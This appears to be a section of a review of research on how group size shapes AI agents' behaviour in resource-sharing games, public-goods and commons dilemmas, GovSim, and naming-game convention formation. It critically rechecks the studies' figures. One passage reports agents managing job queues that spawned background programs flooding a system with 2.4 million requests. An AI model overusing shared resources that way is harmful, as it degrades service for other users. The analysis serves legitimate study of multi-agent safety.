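Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with commercial language models in groups of three or four. The agents knew the group size and the resource's capacity, and saw the attendance in the previous five to ten rounds. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. The random baseline was 31.25%.

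The gap between larger and smaller models may not be due to size. Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the personalities in the prompts and the method of adding randomness. They also give no confidence intervals for the comparison. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, groups told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, while groups told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89%.

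The proposed mechanism, that agents with similar reasoning synchronise and so increase the variance of demand, can't alone produce an overload rate of 72.5%. An overload requires at least three requests, so if average demand were two, at most two thirds of rounds could be overloads. The larger models must therefore have requested the resource too often. Four independent agents that each requested it 74% of the time would produce the same overload rate without synchronising. Members of the optimistic groups also requested it too often, about 90% of the time, and their actions were almost uncorrelated.

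The instructions may have contributed to the overload. The agents were told to maximise their own payoff, and each won a point by entering when there was room or staying out when there wasn't. For three agents and a capacity of one, Mori and Johnson show that the expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p), where p is each agent's probability of entering. This is highest at p = 1/2, where the resource is overloaded half the time, compared with 26% of the time at the baseline of p = 1/3. Agents that pursued the stated goal perfectly would therefore have overloaded the resource more often than the baseline.

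The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In a set of large-model runs at N = 4, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a behavioural cluster whose members requested the resource during an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. But if a group of four overloads the resource in 72.5% of rounds, its members must request it during an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. Those 19 agents would then have raised the cluster's average above 20.6% even if its other 23 members had never contributed to an overload. The 20.6% and 72.5% figures may come from different runs. In any case, groups of three and four agents can't show a trend in agent count.

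### Overload next to idle capacity

With more than one resource, agents can overload one and leave another idle in the same round. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 16 agents that each had one job and chose between the same two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had one round left to finish their jobs. Server A could complete six jobs and server B could complete two. All nine agents saw a record of a successful request at A, and none could see the others' choices.

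Nine agents each send one job to either A, which can complete six, or B, which can complete two. They can complete at most eight jobs, for example when seven choose A and two choose B. If all nine choose A, they complete six jobs, A rejects three requests and B goes unused. If the agents choose independently, all with the same probability, they do best by choosing A about 74% of the time, which gives 7.40 completed jobs on average.

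None of the five models, each tested in 24 groups, reached 7.40 completed jobs. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether the agents crowded A because they didn't know how many others were still waiting. They told Luna and Haiku that nine agents were active. Haiku chose A every time, with or without the number. Luna's reaction depended on the layout of the status report. Its share of requests to A rose from 71% to 92% with a compact report, further from the best independent share, but fell from 100% to 80% with a more detailed one, which was closer to it. The average effect was about zero.

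Giving each agent a random number helped more, even though the agents had no instructions for using it. The experiment used the same 24 numbers in two arrangements, with all nine agents in a group seeing either the same number or different ones. Sol completed 5.12 jobs with shared numbers and 7.25 with different ones, and Gemini completed 5.50 and 7.25. The overall share of requests to A was nearly the same in both arrangements (160 and 158 out of 216 for Sol), so testing agents individually would have shown almost no difference between the arrangements. Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna nearly did, so whether this remedy works depends on the model.

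The study also provides a formula for when crowding costs anything. Let n agents have unfinished jobs, let a and b be the capacities of the two servers, and let h be the number of rounds left. If every agent keeps choosing A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

$$G = \min\{n,\,h(a+b)\} - \min\{n,\,ha\}$$

With capacities of six and two and one round left, the loss is zero for up to six agents, one job for seven, and two jobs for eight or more. Ezaki and colleagues tested six and nine agents. Haiku matched the formula exactly, losing no jobs with six agents and two with nine. Luna lost none with six and 1.96 with nine. The agents made the same choice in both cases, but it led to lost jobs only when demand exceeded A's capacity.

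Adding capacity in proportion to the number of agents wouldn't remove the loss. Suppose there were 90 agents, with room for 60 on server A and 20 on server B. If every agent still chose A, the group would lose a quarter of the 80 attainable jobs, the same fraction as with nine agents. If each agent instead chose independently, with a 72% chance of picking A, the group would lose less than 1%, compared with 7.5% for nine agents using the best independent strategy. The gap between independent and unanimous agents would widen with group size, although nobody has run this experiment with 90 agents.

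All these games limit each agent to one request per round, but real software may have no such limit. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that asked for access 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. This is one observation with a single number of agents, so it doesn't show how the result changes with N. But it shows that requests can far outnumber agents, so a baseline for such a system would also have to count requests per agent.

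## Free-riding in larger groups

Agents usually gain nothing from overloading a server, but in a social dilemma each agent earns more by contributing less or taking more. If they all do so, everyone ends up worse off. An agent free-rides when it benefits from others' contributions without making its own. Economists have often assumed that free-riding gets worse as groups grow, and Willis and colleagues found this pattern among strategies written by language models. But their larger groups also faced different incentives, so the number of agents may not fully explain the result.

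### Payoffs in the three games

Willis and colleagues use three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoffs per round, where c is the number of cooperators among n players and S is the stock of a shared resource.

| Game | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 2c/n | 2c/n + 1 |
| Collective risk | 2 if c is at least n/2, otherwise 0 | 3 if c is at least n/2, otherwise 1 |
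| Common pool resource | S/(2n) | S/n |

In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2/n of it, so in any single round a player does better by keeping the stake. In the collective risk game, a player does better by contributing if that contribution decides whether the group reaches half, because the player gives up 1 and gains 2. Otherwise, the player does better by defecting.

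The common pool resource is something like a forest, and defectors harvest twice as much as cooperators. After the harvest, a stock of S′ = cS/(2n) remains, and it regrows according to

$$S_{t+1} = \min\{S' + 2S'(1 - S'/K),\; K\}$$

where K is the capacity. If everyone cooperates when the stock is full, they take half of it and it grows back completely. If everyone defects, they take all of it and earn nothing for the rest of the game. Willis and colleagues set K to 4n, so larger groups have a proportionally larger resource.

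### Strategies that play at any group size

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game for each of two attitudes, Collective and Selfish. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, to avoid depending on a single word.

The prompts asked for strategies that work with any number of players, so the same code plays in groups of 4 and groups of 256. Its behaviour can change with group size only through its inputs. GPT's most typical Collective strategy for the public goods game contributes if at least half the group did so in the previous round, which means 2 players in a group of 4 and 32 in a group of 64. Claude's most typical Selfish strategy contributes only if at least two opponents did so in the previous round, whatever the size of the group.

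In the self-play experiment, Willis and colleagues formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's strategies and varied the share that were Collective. They ran 200 games for each mix. The effect of group size depended on the game and the model.

In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies kept welfare fairly high even in all-Selfish groups, because its Selfish strategies often start by contributing. With Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%. Willis and colleagues describe no clear effect of group size in this game.

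In the collective risk game, welfare in mostly Selfish groups fell faster as the groups got larger. Claude's strategies needed a Collective share of about 40% for high welfare, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Groups with many more Collective agents than that had lower welfare, because contributions beyond the required half are wasted.

In the common pool game, Gemini's results changed most sharply with group size. Its groups of four did well with any mix of attitudes, but even its all-Collective groups reached a welfare efficiency of only 50% with 64 agents. Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size, while their mostly Selfish groups got worse as they grew. A test with four agents would therefore have ranked Gemini as the safest of the three models for this game, but a test with 64 would have reversed the ranking.

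### Imitation among 512 users

The second experiment adds a process by which users choose their assistants. Each of 512 users has a model and an attitude, and draws a strategy from the matching set. In every generation, users play four games in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one randomly chosen other user and is more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if they earned more. The copying probability is

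$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two users' earnings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly earnings matter (1 in the main experiment). A small rate of random change keeps every option available. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations.

| Game | Welfare efficiency, n = 4 | Welfare efficiency, n = 64 | Collective share, n = 4 | Collective share, n = 64 |
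|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare in groups of 64 is worse than the table suggests. In the public goods game, efficiency equals the share of players who contribute, so their near-zero efficiency means that almost no one contributed. In the collective risk game, a group of 64 scores 24% even if every player refuses to contribute, so the 23% in the table doesn't show that these groups ever averted the disaster. Groups of four scored 57%, well above the 14% they would get if everyone refused.

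Selfish GPT strategies were the most common in the public goods game at n = 64, with 65% of users, and in the collective risk game, with 80%. Selfish Claude strategies were the most common in the common pool game, with 38%.

The drop in welfare from small to large groups doesn't depend on the exact value of $\beta$. When $\beta$ was a quarter as large, efficiency in the public goods game fell from 71% at n = 4 to 19% at n = 64, and when $\beta$ was four times as large, it fell from 49% to 1%. The other two games also showed a large gap between small and large groups at both values.

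### Incentives that changed with group size

These results show that larger groups did worse in these games, but several incentives changed along with the number of players. The first three rows of the table below follow from the payoffs, and the last row follows from drawing groups at random.

| Quantity | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: a player's own return on a contribution of 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
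| Collective risk: chance of being decisive if each other player contributes half the time | 37.5% | 10% |
| Common pool: a player's own later loss from defecting once, which gains 2 immediately | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Groups made up only of Collective agents, if half of all users are Collective | 6% | almost none |

The public goods figures fall because Willis and colleagues fix the multiplier at 2 for every group size. Each contribution is doubled and then split among all the agents, so the contributor's share shrinks as the group grows. Economists call this share the marginal per capita return. A researcher could hold it at 0.5 by raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64.

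In the collective risk game, a player's contribution is decisive only if exactly one of the three others contributes in a group of four, or exactly 31 of the 63 others in a group of 64. This is less likely in the larger group, and the difference is much larger when contributions are rarer. If each other player contributes 30% of the time, the chance is 44% in the group of four and less than 0.1% in the group of 64.

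The common pool figures are based on a case in which one player defects once, when the stock is full, and everyone cooperates afterwards. The defector harvests 2 extra units, and the stock is lower for several rounds while it recovers. All players share that loss, so the defector bears less of it in a larger group, even though the resource per player stays the same.

Willis and colleagues mentioned both factors in the abstract of their first version, from February 2026, which warned of poor outcomes "when the relative benefit of cooperation diminishes and population sizes increase". The current abstract mentions only larger groups. (It also drops the earlier claim that newer models produce worse outcomes than older ones.)

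### Group selection

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains why cooperation survives better in small groups. Cooperators earn less than defectors in the same group, but a group full of cooperators earns more than other groups. If such groups are common enough, cooperators can earn more on average than defectors, and other users copy them. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective by chance, compared with about one in $2^{64}$ groups of 64.

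However, unconditional contributors can't succeed through chance groupings alone. In randomly formed groups, they earn on average 1 − 2/n less per round than players who never contribute, a gap of 0.5 at n = 4 and 0.97 at n = 64. To succeed, contributors need to stop contributing when others don't.

In a simplified example, half the agents are Collective and half are Selfish. Collective agents contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else did, while Selfish agents never contribute. In groups of four, a Collective agent loses 0.5 on average in the first round, but it has a one in eight chance of meeting three other Collective agents and then earning 1 extra in each of the 19 remaining rounds. Its expected advantage over a Selfish agent is 19/8 − 0.5, or about 1.9 per game. In groups of 64, it loses 0.97 in the first round and almost never recovers it.

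In this example, raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would not restore cooperation. The first-round loss would be 0.5 again, but all-Collective groups would still almost never form. Strategies that tolerate some defectors can succeed in less unusual groups, but their chances also depend on group size. If half of all users are Collective, the standard deviation of the Collective share between groups is 25 percentage points at n = 4 and 6 points at n = 64. Large groups closely resemble the population average, so few of them do well enough for others to want to copy their members.

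The sensitivity tests give this explanation some support. In the public goods game, groups of four reached 49% efficiency when $\beta$ was 4, while groups of 64 reached only 19% when $\beta$ was 0.25. If small groups did better only because their earnings favoured defectors less strongly, this sixteenfold difference in $\beta$ should have removed or reversed the gap. It is more likely that cooperative strategies are sometimes profitable in groups of four.

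The common pool game fits the explanation less well. At n = 4, Gemini strategies made up 84% of the population, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish. When $\beta$ was 4, Selfish Gemini strategies reached 87% and efficiency was 94%. Evidently, the good outcome did not require a Collective attitude, because Gemini's Selfish strategies are restrained in small groups.

### Human experiments that separated size from return

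*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) addressed the same confound in human subjects by comparing groups of 4 and 10 and varying the return separately. Larger groups free-rode more when the return fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, there was no statistical evidence that size mattered, and if anything, groups of 10 contributed slightly more.

Ten people may be too few to behave like a large group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the design to 100 people in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. In each of ten rounds, students divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid the owner 1 cent per token, and a group account, which paid every member either 0.30 or 0.75 cents per token. The table gives the multiplier (return times group size) for each combination, with the number of experiments in brackets.

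| Group size | Return of 0.30 | Return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 (17) | 3 (10) |
| 10 | 3 (16) | 7.5 (10) |
| 40 | 12 (6) | 30 (6) |
| 100 | 30 (3) | 75 (3) |

Each column holds the return constant and varies group size. At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10, contrary to the usual assumption that larger groups contribute less. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference.

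Willis and colleagues instead hold the multiplier constant. With a multiplier of 3, groups of four consistently contributed more than groups of ten. With a multiplier of 30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed about the same. The same experiments can therefore suggest that larger groups are worse, better or no different, depending on what the researcher holds fixed and which sizes are compared.

To afford such large groups, Isaac and colleagues spread the rounds over several weeks and rewarded students with extra course credit. A student who missed a round automatically contributed nothing. By the later rounds, this happened in as many as 60% of decisions in groups of four with the low return, but in only 35% to 45% in groups of 100. Attendance may therefore explain some of the difference in contributions between group sizes. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because three single-session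 experiments with 40 people and cash payments produced even higher contributions.

A low enough return did reduce contributions in large groups. With 40 people and a return of 0.03, contributions declined substantially over the ten rounds, much as they did in small groups with a return of 0.30. Of the conditions with human participants, this one is closest to the 64-agent public goods game, where the return is also about 0.03. The multipliers differed, at 1.2 for the 40 people and 2 for the 64 agents.

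Isaac and colleagues propose that people contribute in the hope of encouraging others, and consider how many would have to respond. If the return is R, a person who contributes one token breaks even when the other N − 1 people contribute a total of (1 − R)/R tokens. In a group of four with a return of 0.30, the others must contribute an average of 0.78 tokens each. In a group of 100 with the same return, the required average is 0.02 tokens. In a group of 40 with a return of 0.03, it is 0.83 tokens.

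In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, a contributor breaks even when one third of the other players contribute at n = 4, and when 49% do at n = 64. By this measure, larger groups are at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the drop in return from 0.50 to 0.03 suggests. The measure doesn't fully explain even human behavior, because it predicts differences between several large-group conditions that Isaac and colleagues did not find.

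*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) compared online public goods games with 4 and 40 people at a constant return of 0.5. More people contributed in the larger groups, which is consistent with the 1994 results. But in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, cooperation fell as groups grew. Whether cooperation rises or falls with group size therefore depends partly on the game.

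### Language models at a constant return

Language models may not respond to group size as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game with groups of four and a return of 0.4. People typically start this game by contributing about half their tokens, then contribute less over time. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models also kept contributing in the last round, even though it was explicitly announced, whereas the Selfish strategies in the Willis experiments almost always defect in the last round.

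*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closest to repeating the human design with language models. Agents contribute between 0 and 10 points per round, and the return stays at 0.4 as group size changes. The paper compares groups of 3, 4 and 6 with 12 agents in total, and groups of 4 and 8 with 16 agents in total. These tests used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters.

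Muralidharan and colleagues tested whether certain treatments still worked in groups of other sizes, so they report how the treatment effects changed but not how much groups of each size contributed. One treatment asks agents privately what others typically contribute and what would be appropriate, and includes the answers in later prompts. It raised contributions by 0.62 points less in groups of eight than in groups of four. Treated agents may have contributed less in the larger groups, or untreated agents may have contributed more. Average contributions by group size would show which.

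They also varied the total population while keeping groups at four agents. The same treatment raised contributions by 1.27 points with 12 or 16 agents and by 1.32 points with 20. This is some evidence that total population matters little when group size stays the same, at least over this narrow range.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) covers more group sizes (3, 4, 5, 8 and 10) but doesn't appear to separate the effect of group size from the effect of the return on contributions. Its prompts for groups of five and eight both double the pool, so each member's return per unit contributed falls from 0.40 in the smaller group to 0.25 in the larger one.

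Willis and colleagues could fill this gap without new model calls, because their public goods strategies take the multiplier as an input and could be run with a multiplier of 32 in groups of 64. This change alone would introduce the opposite confound, because universal contribution would earn each player 32 per round instead of 2. Some strategies would also behave differently. For example, Gemini's most typical Collective strategy continues to contribute if at least n/k players did, where n is the group size and k is the multiplier, so two contributors out of 64 would be enough.

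Crossing several group sizes with several returns, as Isaac and colleagues did, would help to separate these effects. Every return has to be between 1/n and 1, where n is the size of the smallest group. With a return of 0.03 in a group of four, the multiplier would be 0.12, so contributions would reduce the group's total payoff.

### Group size in GovSim

Many experiments on shared resources with live language models build on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its best-known scenario, agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. A run counts as a survival if the resource lasts 12 months.

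The standard setting has five agents, who can each sustainably catch 10 tons a month. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, survived in 53% of runs, and most of the other models never survived. Piatti and colleagues also started runs with four GPT-4o agents and added a greedy newcomer after three months. Only 33% of these runs survived. Because the comparison is with standard groups of five, the lower survival rate reflects the selfish agent more than group size. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, so the drop is from eight survivals to five.

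Adding agents to this lake would change the task as well as the group size. The sustainable catch would still be 50 tons, so 50 agents could take only 1 ton each, and with more than 50 some would have to take nothing, because catches are in whole tons. Each agent would also have less incentive to hold back. A ton left in a lake below capacity becomes two tons the next month, which is 0.4 tons per agent if five share it equally and 0.04 if 50 do. A lake that grew with the number of agents would keep the catch per agent constant, as the common pool game in the Willis experiments does, but each agent would still get back less of what it left in the lake as the group grew.

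GovSim's over-usage measure would also need adjusting for larger groups. The published formula counts an individual catch as excessive only if it exceeds the sustainable catch for the entire group. As the number of agents grows and individual catches get smaller, the score could fall even while the group overfishes.

Work that builds on GovSim has mostly stayed close to the original group size. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, kept five agents. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three and five, and varies which agents are connected in the groups of five. Comparing the two sizes could at most suggest the direction of a group-size effect, and the comparison would need to be limited to fully connected groups because both sizes share only that arrangement.

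## How shared conventions amplify or reverse a model's bias

Conventions don't involve the conflict in the free-riding games, where each agent could gain at the group's expense. Drivers, for example, mostly don't mind whether everyone keeps left or right, as long as they all do the same. But agents that only need to match one another can still settle on a convention that most of them would not have chosen alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, final version published August 2026) shows how this depends on the number of agents.

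### The naming game

The experiments use the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each interaction, the simulator picks two of the N agents at random. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "man" or "woman", without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then adds the two words and the result to its memory, which holds its last five encounters.

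A population round consists of N interactions, so each agent takes part in two per round on average. A run reaches consensus when at least 98% of the last 3N interactions were matches. Otherwise it stops after 1,000 rounds.

Agents are not told that they belong to a population. The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, lists the remembered rounds, and instructs the model to say, as an outside observer, what Player 1 should play. The choices of up to five different partners therefore appear as the choices of a single Player 2. Flint and colleagues cast the model as an observer to avoid triggering its safety training, and they randomised the order of the two words because models can favour an option for its position.

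### Individual and collective bias

Individual bias is an agent's tendency to pick one word over the other when its memory is empty. Flint and colleagues count an agent as neutral if its probability of picking each word is within about 0.7 percentage points of 50%. Collective bias is a whole population's tendency to settle on one word over the other, measured as the share of runs that reach consensus on a given word.

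The convention a group settles on can differ from its agents' initial bias because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it reacts to later encounters. In a hypothetical example, two agents choose between words A and B until they match, then keep that word.

| Chance of choosing A at first | Chance of choosing A after a mismatch | Runs that settle on A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
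| 40% | 80% | 61% |

In the second row, both agents first choose A in a quarter of runs, both first choose B in another quarter, and their first choices differ in the remaining half. After a mismatch, both agents choose A with probability 36% and both choose B with probability 16%, so A eventually wins 36/52, or 69%, of these runs. A therefore wins about 60% of all runs, which is the first 25% plus half of 69%.

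The three rows show the three effects that Flint and colleagues describe. Interaction amplifies a bias in the first row, creates one among neutral agents in the second, and reverses one in the third. In an older version of the naming game, where each agent's bias is fixed regardless of what it remembers, interaction can only amplify the bias.

### Simulating a million agents

A single round with a million agents would take two million model calls. Flint and colleagues avoided this cost by recording each model's behaviour in advance. With two words, an encounter has four possible records, because the agent and its partner can each have said either word. The number of possible memories is therefore

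$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}365$$

The simulation uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words when given the prompt for each memory. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and draws a word at random according to them.

These agents stand in for live models, and the 2025 preprint reports two checks of the method. The first used Microsoft's Phi-4 with the words "his" and "her" and a memory of three encounters. For each of the 64 possible full memories, the researchers collected 1,000 live answers and compared them with the extracted probability. Four of the 64 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three.

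The second check compared whole live and simulated populations for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results agreed closely. Each live result came from only 50 runs, with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, or 20 runs for Llama, with a standard error of up to 11. The check could therefore have missed a small discrepancy, though not a large one.

### Populations of 24

Flint and colleagues tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. All agents in a population were based on the same model. For each of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, they ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents. The following effects appeared in both Llama and GPT populations.

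| Word pair | Individual agents | Populations of 24 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Favour "Mexican" | Favour "Mexican" more strongly | Amplification |
| White, African | Neutral | Favour "African" | Induction |
| straight, gay | Favour "straight" | Favour "gay" | Reversal |

These effects varied in strength across models. Llama populations settled on the same word in nearly every run for each pair, whereas GPT populations had only mild collective biases. Individual Qwen agents were close to neutral, but Qwen populations ranged from weakly to strongly biased depending on the words. Phi came closest to matching the older model with fixed biases, but still differed strongly from that model for five of the eleven pairs.

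Similar individual biases could also lead to opposite conventions. For "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same bias in all four models. Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT and Llama populations converged on "his".

### Outcomes in larger populations

GPT's mild bias at 24 agents did not last as populations grew. Individual GPT agents were neutral on "White" and "African".

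| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Unlike the size effects that arise without interaction, this one changes the average. If neutral agents chose independently, about half of them would say "African" at any population size. When they interact, the average share rises from one half to nearly all as the population grows from one agent to 1,000. If "African" stood for a harmful action, the harm rate would roughly double over that range, and if "White" did, it would fall to almost zero.

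For every model and word pair, the word that wins more often, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word, won a growing share of runs as the number of agents increased. Above a threshold size, every run that could reach consensus settled on the strong word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

Whether one word wins "every run" depends partly on the number of runs. If the other word would win 0.3% of the time, 1,000 runs would still have a 5% chance of including no such win. A researcher who did 20 runs per population size would usually see one word win every run at a smaller population than a researcher who did 1,000. The threshold is therefore a size at which exceptions become too rare to observe, and behaviour doesn't have to change abruptly there.

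Population size can also change the direction of a bias. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", and this preference reversed only in populations of six or more. A researcher who tested only groups of two to five would have found no reversal and might have expected larger groups to settle on "straight" too.

Large Llama populations failed to reach consensus on the word pairs "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", although small ones could. A few runs with small Qwen populations also failed to reach it on "husband" and "wife".

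### Early luck and the pull of the strong word

In a small population, a few random choices can decide the outcome. When two of three agents happen to choose the same word, most of the population immediately remembers it, and the third agent will probably meet one of them next. The agents can agree on either word, and they do so within a few rounds. Because first choices have so much influence, the results stay fairly close to the agents' individual biases.

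In a large population, early matches occur on both words, so neither gains much of a lead by luck. Most agents then have mixed memories for a while, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to them. All agents share the same tendencies because they are copies of one model. A slight tendency towards one word makes it more common in the agents' memories, which makes them choose it even more often.

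The time to consensus supports this explanation. At intermediate sizes, some runs reach consensus quickly by chance, while others stay mixed for much longer. The most common time to consensus grows with the logarithm of N, as it does in the older model when agents reach agreement by coordinating. As populations grow further, runs that end on the weaker word take longer than runs that end on the stronger one, until no runs end on the weaker word. Beyond the threshold, the typical time levels off and varies less between runs.

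### The mean-field equation

Flint and colleagues also calculated the mean-field limit, which is the behaviour predicted for a very large population, where random differences between runs vanish. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, one of the 1,365 possibilities. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

The sum is the rate at which agents enter state k, and the last term is the rate at which they leave it, since each encounter updates an agent's memory. An agent in state i meets one in state j at a rate proportional to $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that this meeting moves the first agent into state k. $P_k(i,j)$ follows from the extracted probabilities. For example, if the first agent says "African" with probability 0.6 and the second says "White" with probability 0.3, the first has an 18% chance of adding "I said African,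 my partner said White" to its memory. One unit of time is one encounter per agent.

A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes, so $dx_k/dt = 0$ for every state. Full consensus is a fixed point if agents that remember only one word always choose that word again. There are normally two such points, one for each word.

A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For example, almost everyone may use one word while a few agents have the other in memory. To test whether these exceptions die out, the researchers calculate $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of the equations near the fixed point. The disturbance eventually changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, so it shrinks if $\lambda$ is negative and grows if $\lambda$ is positive.

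GPT and Llama populations both converge on "African" rather than "White", but for different reasons, according to the preprint's eigenvalues ($\lambda$). For Llama, $\lambda$ is −0.45 at the "African" consensus and +0.43 at the "White" one, so even a large population that agreed on "White" would abandon it after a small disturbance. For GPT, $\lambda$ is −0.92 at "African" and −0.62 at "White", so both conventions are stable. A disturbance to a "White" consensus would shrink to about 54% of its size with each further encounter per agent.

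When both conventions are stable, which one the population adopts depends on its starting point. The starting points that lead to a convention form its basin of attraction. All agents in these simulations start with empty memories. For GPT, this starting point is in the basin of "African", so a sufficiently large population always adopts "African". If most agents already remembered "White", the population could adopt "White" instead. Both conventions are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations, including all those for GPT and Phi, so the certain outcome in large populations usually depends on the agents starting with empty memories.

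Basins also suggest how quickly the outcome should become certain as the number of agents grows. Suppose the weaker word wins only when early luck carries the population across the boundary between basins. Random variation in the words' shares is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with ten times as many agents, the boundary is about 3.2 times as many standard deviations away. "White" won 28% of GPT runs with ten agents. If the variation is normally distributed, that should fall to about 3.3% with 100 agents, and the simulations gave 1.9%. Starting from the result for three agents, the same calculation gives 32% at ten, compared with the actual 28%. In both cases it underestimates how quickly the weaker word's wins decline, but it gives the right order of magnitude even though it treats all the luck as happening at the start.

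Stability also explains why some populations fail to converge. For Llama with "less" and "more", both consensus points are unstable, so the population moves away from agreement on either word and remains mixed. For "old" and "young", one point is unstable and the other is marginal, with $\lambda$ so close to zero that small disturbances do not clearly grow or shrink.

Testing only an agent's first choice would miss the collective bias, but testing its responses to all 1,365 possible memories was enough to predict it. Every probability in the simulations and the equation came from querying one model by itself. Quadir's article about the study therefore seems too strong in concluding that no amount of testing single agents would reveal such collective outcomes. Testing every memory quickly becomes impractical, however, as the number of words grows. With ten words instead of two, there would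 be about 10 billion possible memories.

### A formula for small biases

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found a similar pattern with a simpler model. Each agent has a probability for each word. In each interaction, one agent draws m words according to its probabilities and sends them to a listener, which moves its own probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it received. Even if agents have no bias, random draws lead them to agree on a word, but which word wins is random. Tanaka calls this "memetic drift", by analogy with genetic drift.

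Tanaka then adds a small constant bias h towards one of two words whenever an agent speaks. The probability that this word wins is approximately

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

and luck gives way to bias at a population of around $\alpha/(mh)$. Take m = 1, $\alpha$ = 0.2 and h = 0.01, which makes an otherwise undecided agent say the favoured word 50.25% of the time. The word wins 60% of runs with eight agents and practically all runs with 800, and the crossover is at about 20 agents. By sampling one agent's answers, a researcher would need about 150,000 of them just to get a margin of error as small as this bias. Flint and colleagues would count such an agent as neutral, so what looks like induction in a very large population could sometimes be amplification of a tiny individual bias.

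Tanaka found the same change with live GPT-4o agents that chose between "Dog" and "Cat" with no reward for matching. The winner varied between runs with eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. In further experiments with neutral invented labels, the number of interactions needed for consensus grew roughly with N² for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, as the theory predicts.

The formula also implies that agents that exchange more words at a time will reach the crossover in smaller populations, because each message is less noisy. Tanaka tested part of this mechanism with GPT-4o and found that the early random movement towards agreement fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of words exchanged at a time.

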